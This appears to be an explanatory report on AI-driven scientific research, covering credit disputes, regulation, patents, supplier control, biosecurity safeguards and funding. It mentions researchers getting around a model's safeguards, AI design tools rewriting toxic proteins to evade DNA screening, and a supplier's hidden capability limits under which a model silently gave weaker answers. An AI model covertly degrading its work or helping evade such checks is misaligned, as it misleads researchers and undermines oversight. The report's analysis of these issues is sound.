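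Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists have no access to them. As further evidence, Yoon and colleagues report that the agents' transcripts from the search show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. They trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

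No public evidence shows that Mestre's work reached Anthropic's agents. The 2022 data were an obvious place for anyone to look, and Mestre accepts that coincidences happen in a field where people do similar things. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, based on CNN's reporting, quotes him as saying that he can't demonstrate that Anthropic took his work. He considers it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. But outsiders can't rule out that his work reached the agents, because a transcript of the search can show that Claude looked at the right sequences but not whether something in its training made it more likely to pick them out.

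Anthropic could reduce the doubt by publishing the exact prompts and letting an independent auditor search the training data for Mestre's terms and sequences. It could also rerun the original search with a model whose training ended before he shared anything about the repeats. If that model found them, the suspicion would largely disappear, but a failure would be ambiguous because an older model is also weaker.

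Both sides agree that the system exists but disagree about who deserves credit. If Mestre's account is right, his unpublished work partly confirms Anthropic's result, since two groups found the same genes. Scientists usually award priority to whoever publishes first, which favours Anthropic. They also expect people to acknowledge work they knew about, but whether that applies here depends on what Claude had been exposed to, which nobody has established. Claude searched the literature before reporting its find. A literature search can't detect a colleague's unpublished draft, but people in the field could have. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many of them already knew about these systems.

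Credit within Anthropic is also hard to divide. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real shift, because the agents received a broad direction and had to judge what was interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Mestre adds that the search was confined to one family of enzymes, in data that experts had already processed. All three can be right, because the agent picked out the pattern after experts chose where it would look, and experts then recognised that the report was worth testing.

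A second case followed in November. Vaults are hollow particles of unknown function, and Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) presents the first three-dimensional structure of one from the group of simple organisms that includes bacteria. Claude helped choose 44 genes to test, and seven of them produced vault-like particles. Yuzhen Ye, a bioinformatician at Indiana University, thinks the work owed at least as much to conventional experiments as to AI, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, said it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources. Mestre had been using Claude to write software that models how such proteins assemble, and he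 finds this second overlap suspicious too. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Anthropic again denies any influence.

The dispute may change how scientists use these systems even if nobody proves a leak. Mestre is moving his projects away from Claude, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before giving unpublished results to AI tools. Researchers get the most from an assistant when they tell it everything, but fear of losing priority gives them a reason to withhold information. Posting a dated preprint earlier would protect their claim to priority, but it would also show competitors what to work on.

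### Evidence that patients depend on

A mistaken claim about a virus mostly wastes researchers' time, but when a result affects patients, regulators want to know how much a decision depends on the AI system and what would happen if that decision were wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its draft guidance of January 2025 on these two factors. A company has to state the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role, then assess the risk. It then has to plan and run tests in proportion to that risk, document the results, and decide whether the model is good enough for that role.

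The guidance gives two examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants are at low enough risk to go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The risk of relying on the model is high because nothing else would catch a wrong prediction in time. In the second, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch. The risk is lower because a separate measurement supports the decision. The break-even calculation follows the same reasoning, since the reliability a system needs depends on both the loss from a missed error and the share of errors caught.

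The FDA left drug discovery out of this guidance. A company wouldn't have to justify the model that suggested a drug such as ripasudil, because the drug itself would still go through laboratory tests and trials, but it would have to justify a model that selected the patients or analysed the outcomes, because an error there could corrupt the evidence used to evaluate the drug.

European rules are similar. Under the European Medicines Agency's 2024 paper on AI, the company applying for approval is responsible for showing that its models and data are fit for purpose. In January 2026 the two agencies published ten joint principles, in which they asked companies to define what each AI system is for and to keep a traceable record of where the data came from and how they were processed. The World Health Organization also stressed documentation, a clear statement of intended use, and validation on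 outside data in its 2023 advice to regulators of AI in health.

A journal mostly relies on authors' word and investigates if someone complains, whereas a drug regulator can demand the data before anyone sells the product, and can refuse approval. The company seeking approval also has money at stake and staff to do the checking, which a single author often lacks.

### Responsible in name only?

The main argument for keeping a named person responsible is that people respond to consequences. A scientist who may have to retract a paper has a reason to check it before publication. A named person can also explain a choice, hand over the data, correct the record and be barred from submitting again. We can accept this argument without settling whether AI systems can be responsible, because it requires only that somebody suffers if the work is careless and can repair the damage.

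The objection to relying on a scientist's signature is that signing doesn't give the scientist the time or expertise to check the result. Suppose an agent produces five papers a day and a scientist needs a day to check one. The scientist can vouch for only a fifth of them, and if they sign the rest, readers learn only whom to blame. Some results are also too difficult for the signer to check, as when OpenAI published proofs that even specialists found hard to read. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This can be worse than having no one responsible, because readers may assume that someone has checked the result.

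Scientists already sign for work they can't check. A geneticist may not be able to verify a co-author's statistics, and nobody could check every part of a particle-physics experiment with thousands of authors. ICMJE's fourth condition allows for this because it requires authors to make sure that questions about the work get answered, which they can do by asking the colleague who did that part. But this works because the colleague has relevant training, remembers the choices and would be embarrassed by a mistake. An agent's later explanation of what it did may be only a plausible reconstruction, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone asks. The log of the original run is more reliable evidence, if someone kept it.

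A person can take real responsibility for a result only if they have access to the data, code and logs, enough expertise to question them, enough time, and the power to stop publication. ICMJE's 2026 update added a section on authors' access to data, which covers part of the first condition. Journals could cover more of it by asking authors to state which parts of AI-produced work a person checked, and how. At present, a signature doesn't show whether someone reran the analysis from the raw files or only read the report, which are very different assurances.

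A strong verifier reduces how much the signer has to check. If Lean has accepted a proof, the signer only needs to confirm that the theorem is the intended one and that it is new. An interpretation of biological data has no such verifier, so the signer has to follow the reasoning. A laboratory that wants its signatures to show that someone has checked the work therefore can't publish such interpretations faster than its people can check them, however quickly its agents write.

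## Who would control automated research?

A scientist who is responsible for a result may not own it, may not have chosen the question, and may lose access to the model that produced it. Patent law and contracts determine who owns a discovery. AI companies and governments decide who may use the strongest models and for what, and funders choose many of the questions. In 2026 people and institutions still owned what AI systems found, because only humans can be inventors under patent law. Control over the models was more concentrated, with public programmes in the US and Britain relying on models from a few American companies. In June a US government order led one of those companies to switch off its newest models for everyone.

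### Can anyone patent what an AI system invents?

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. Drug companies rely on patents to recover the cost of trials, so it may be hard to find a sponsor for a drug candidate that nobody can patent.

Stephen Thaler, an American technologist, tested whether an AI system could be an inventor by applying for US patents on a flashing light beacon and a drinks container based on fractal geometry. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of both, and claimed that neither he nor anyone else met the usual criteria for inventorship, according to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022). The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). US law says that an inventor is an "individual",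 and the court consulted earlier cases, dictionaries and a statute on the meaning of common legal words, all of which suggested that an individual is a human being (Fed Circuit Blog, 2022). The decision rested on the wording of the law, so the court didn't have to consider whether DABUS could invent anything.

Most AI-assisted research is harder to classify, because people do part of the work. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) replaced its 2024 guidance for examiners with *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which treats an AI system as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. Inventorship depends on whether a person conceived the invention. That person must have had a specific, settled idea of the complete invention, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research. A general goal or a research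 plan is not enough. The 2024 guidance had borrowed a test for joint inventors, based on how much the person contributed. The USPTO dropped this approach because an AI system isn't a person and can't be a joint inventor, but it still uses the test to resolve claims among several people.

The new standard could be awkward to apply to the Robin project. People named the disease, which sounds like a general goal, and Robin proposed ripasudil. But the guidance also accepts that AI tools "generate ideas" and that inventors may use ideas from others. A scientist who read Robin's suggestion, understood it and decided to test it might have conceived the treatment, or might only have been the first person to read about it. The guidance has no rule that clearly separates the two. Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* advises applicants to make sure that at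 least one person conceived each element that defines the invention, which gives laboratories a new reason to record who contributed each idea.

Lawyers disagree about how much the guidance changed. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law is the same and that the patent office is telling examiners to be more flexible. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call it a significant policy shift. The office also presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, which may matter more to a drug company. A doubtful claim of inventorship will therefore often get through, and the company may have paid for years of trials before a competitor challenges the patent in court.

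Other countries mostly require a human inventor too, but they don't all apply the same test to the human's contribution. In 2021 a board of appeal at the European Patent Office ruled that an inventor must have legal capacity, which excludes machines. The board added that it knew of no case law preventing the user or owner of such a machine from naming themselves as the inventor, and the office doesn't check whether the named inventor is the true one. The UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's applications in 2023. AI Law Wiki's *Thaler v Vidal* lists Germany and South Korea among the countries that also refused, although Germany's highest civil court let Thaler name himself and mention DABUS's part. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether applications meet the legal requirements for an invention.

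These differences matter to anyone who files a patent application abroad first and wants to claim that filing date in the US. The USPTO will not accept the claim if the foreign application names only an AI tool as inventor. If it names both a person and an AI system, the US application must list only the person.

If no human qualifies as an inventor, the finding can't get a valid US patent. Its discoverer can keep it secret or publish it, and once it is published, anyone may use it and nobody else can patent it. Publication is better for other scientists, but secrecy may be more profitable, so a strict rule on inventorship could lead companies to hide some AI discoveries. A drug can sometimes succeed commercially without a patent, because regulators protect some newly approved drugs from copies for a period, whoever invented them. Much of science, including mathematical theorems, can't be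 patented whether a person or a model discovered it.

### What contracts decide

Employees usually assign their inventions to their university or company, and the partners in a project divide the rights by contract. The large AI companies' standard business terms have generally given customers whatever rights exist in a model's output. When no person qualifies as the inventor, these terms don't give the customer a patent right, because the AI company has none to transfer.

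Terms of service can also limit what customers study. Anthropic says that using Claude to develop competing models breaches its terms (quoted in Willison, 2026). A chemist will seldom notice this rule, but it applies directly to the work of a researcher who builds language models.

Suppliers may also want a share of the discoveries. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that licensing and agreements based on intellectual property would let the company share in the value that AI creates in fields such as drug discovery. A royalty could suit a small laboratory that can't afford to pay for the model upfront. But the supplier would then have a financial interest in some customers' projects while also serving those customers' competitors.

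A contract also has to cover what goes into the model. Unpublished data, failed experiments and conversations with an agent may be more valuable to a competitor than the final paper. After the dispute over the enzyme system, a careful laboratory would want to know whether the supplier may train on this material, who can read it and when the supplier deletes it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one option, where large customers keep the stored data on infrastructure they control. Until that is ready, eligible customers can have Anthropic retain nothing. In either case, the laboratory is responsible for keeping the log it would need to defend its result.

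When a third company owns the robots, as Ginkgo and Molecule.one do, the contract should also say who may reuse the measurements. Results from thousands of failed reactions have little value to a chemist who wants one product, but they could be used to train the next model. The executive order that created the US Genesis Mission, a federal programme on AI for science, requires the government to set policies on ownership and licensing, including for innovations from AI-directed experiments.

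### When a supplier withdraws its model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to selected users. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

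The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Whether or not this is true, researchers in the United States and abroad lost access to the model. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* advises firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model. This advice is harder to follow in research than in an office, because using a different model can change the result. A team that switches models halfway through a study may have to repeat the first half.

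Open-weight models, which users can download, offer more protection. A laboratory with its own copy can run the same version for years, and no supplier can switch it off. But the laboratory needs its own computers, and these models have usually been weaker than the best closed ones.

A supplier can also make a model worse without withdrawing it. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's documentation that the model would give weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest, it apologised and promised to make the limits visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Hidden limits can produce false findings. If a model does a poor job of testing a new training method without telling the researcher, the researcher may wrongly conclude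 that the method doesn't work. Visible limits reduce this risk, though they still stop some work.

Some results come from models that outsiders have never been able to use. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude improved on decades-old work related to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. OpenAI used an internal version of Astra for the ten mathematical results it announced in the summer. Willison notes that OpenAI published Lean proofs, a paper and the model's reconstruction of how it found each proof, but not the prompts or the number of problems the model had failed to solve.

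Anyone can still check those proofs without the model, but claims about a model's work in biology can be harder to check. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Two outside organisations made the measurements, and other laboratories could repeat them on the same proteins. But only laboratories that Anthropic gives access to the model could generate new designs with it and test whether the rate holds.

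### Who may ask dangerous questions?

Anthropic restricts the use of its models in biology because a model that can help design a medicine may also help someone design a weapon, and the same experiment can serve both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A request to study such a toxin looks much the same whether the sender wants to make a drug or a weapon.

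Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Software called a classifier detected these questions and passed them to a less capable model. An August update cut these diversions by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

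Most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be legitimate, because so few requests are dangerous. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. For each dangerous request it catches, it will block about 1,000 harmless ones. That may be justified if the one dangerous request could lead to an epidemic, but the scientists whose work is blocked have no say in setting the threshold.

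Anthropic's alternative is to vet users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it set up with the US government, gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards. In September 2026 the model was available only to some US organisations, although Anthropic planned to add others. A drug researcher in Europe could not fully use either version, because Fable 5.1 passed professional biology questions to older models. Vetting is more precise than blocking a whole subject, but it favours large, well-known institutions, which can prove who they are more easily than a start-up or a laboratory in a poor country.

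DNA suppliers can also check what a laboratory orders. Many compare each order with sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If they find a match, staff examine what the sequence does and ask who the customer is and why they want it. Some matches are harmless, because dangerous organisms share many genes with safe relatives, so a legitimate order can be delayed while staff investigate.

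AI has made this screening harder. In *Science* in 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI design tools could rewrite toxic proteins so that their DNA differed enough from the original to evade some screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed ones would have been toxic. Screening orders also doesn't cover laboratories that make their own DNA. AutoDNA built short strands itself, so a machine of this kind would have to screen each sequence before making it.

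A robotic laboratory also needs a log of who authorised each experiment. In a closed loop, a scientist might approve a harmless goal in the first round and the agent might reach a hazardous design in the fifth. The log would show who made the request, what limits they approved, every change the agent made and who allowed any exceptions. Investigators could then tell whether a careless user or a faulty agent caused a problem. The log would contain the laboratory's unpublished ideas, so scientists will want an independent body to hold it, or at least strict rules on when the supplier or the government may read it.

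### Public money and private models

Governments can influence the agenda by paying for research that companies would not choose. The Genesis Mission, run by the Department of Energy, began in November 2025 and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The department selected the first 26 challenges, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). By July more than 15 agencies had joined. The challenges listed in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) range from childhood cancer to nuclear weapon components. Scientists propose projects and choose their methods within the challenges the government has set. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports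 297 projects in the first year.

Some of the money isn't new. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* finds that most of the money in two early rounds, of $320 million and $294 million, came from the department's regular budget. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, argues that the department is relabelling existing funds. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the money comes from other research, the programme will move scientists towards topics that suit AI without adding much to total research funding.

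The mission's budget was still uncertain in late November. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work at the department. FedScoop reported earlier that the administration's request would also cut the department's Office of Science, a major funder of physics, by 13% to $7.1 billion.

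Companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other support, over five times the Senate figure. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced a total of just over $800 million. The partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). These contributions add to what public money can buy, but they also make a programme with public goals depend on companies that could change their terms.

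Britain spends much less. The government's AI for Science strategy of November 2025 came with up to £137 million and made drug discovery its first priority. ARIA, the public research agency, separately gave 12 teams about £500,000 each to develop AI scientists over nine months. In ARIA's own tests of such systems, Rowstron and Chadha had so far used only models from Google and OpenAI.

Private laboratories can concentrate their money on a single plan. Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants to automate research in physics and chemistry, raised $300 million in its first funding round in 2025. The Genesis Mission's first competition divided a similar budget among 278 projects, or about $1 million each.

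AI companies also fund research on a small scale. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, academic laboratories can apply for up to $50,000 of Claude credits per project. One person using $2,400 a day, as the median OpenAI researcher did in October, would use up the full amount in about 21 working days.

| Funder or laboratory | Who chooses the question | Money | Who gets access |
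|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Agencies set challenges and teams propose projects | Over $5 billion in federal commitments, some of it not new, and $2.5 billion from industry | Selected teams, with robotic laboratories planned for scientists across the US |
| ARIA's AI scientist projects | Teams, within ARIA's call for proposals | About £6 million | 12 selected teams |
| Periodic Labs | The company | $300 million in its first round | Staff and partners |
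| Anthropic's research credits | Researchers propose and Anthropic selects | Up to $50,000 per project | Successful applicants, with biology and chemistry limited to Opus models |

Anthropic assesses the biosecurity risks of applications for credits, and its decisions are final. OpenAI supplied the computing power for a preprint on quantum gravity in November, for which the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran used about 400 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that one critic, Peter Woit, called it a "publicity stunt". A company that pays for research to show what its model can do has a reason to favour spectacular problems over useful but dull ones.

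### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

The broadest evidence comes from Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, who analysed 41.3 million natural science papers for a January 2026 study in *Nature*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI papers covered a 4.6% smaller range of topics. To measure this, the researchers used software that places papers on similar subjects close together, then compared how widely samples of papers with and without AI were spread.

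AI may draw scientists to subjects that are already well studied because it works best where data are plentiful. Each scientist benefits from this, but together they explore fewer subjects. The study can't show that AI caused all of the narrowing, because productive scientists may adopt AI sooner and popular subjects may attract both productive scientists and AI use. The 4.6% difference is also modest, and most of the papers came out before research agents existed.

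Studies conflict on whether AlphaFold has narrowed protein research. AI agents could widen the range of research if they made it cheap to study neglected diseases or obscure organisms, or narrow it if funders preferred projects that a closed loop can score quickly. Funders could test which is happening by tracking the subjects of the projects they support and the ones they reject.

### Opening science up or concentrating power

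Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, expects automation to let "everyday people" ask scientific questions, according to Riddle. This is somewhat plausible, since a person with a good idea and no laboratory could send an experiment to someone else's robots, and an agent could help with the design. OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, which should help researchers whose universities can't afford them.

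Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, worries that people with little training could run experiments with questionable goals and that AI could concentrate power over biology. Strict vetting reduces the first risk but increases the second, because it gives more power to whoever does the vetting. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, makes a similar argument about AI research. He objected that Anthropic could extend its lead by using its best model to develop the next one while limiting others who tried to do the same.

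Kelly and Howard could both be right. Many more people may be able to run experiments while a few companies and governments decide which experiments they can run and with which models. How much power this gives the companies depends on the alternatives. A scientist can go elsewhere when one supplier refuses, if open-weight models and shared laboratories stay close to the best private ones. If these alternatives fall far behind, a refusal could end the project, and the scientist would need a way to appeal to someone outside the company.
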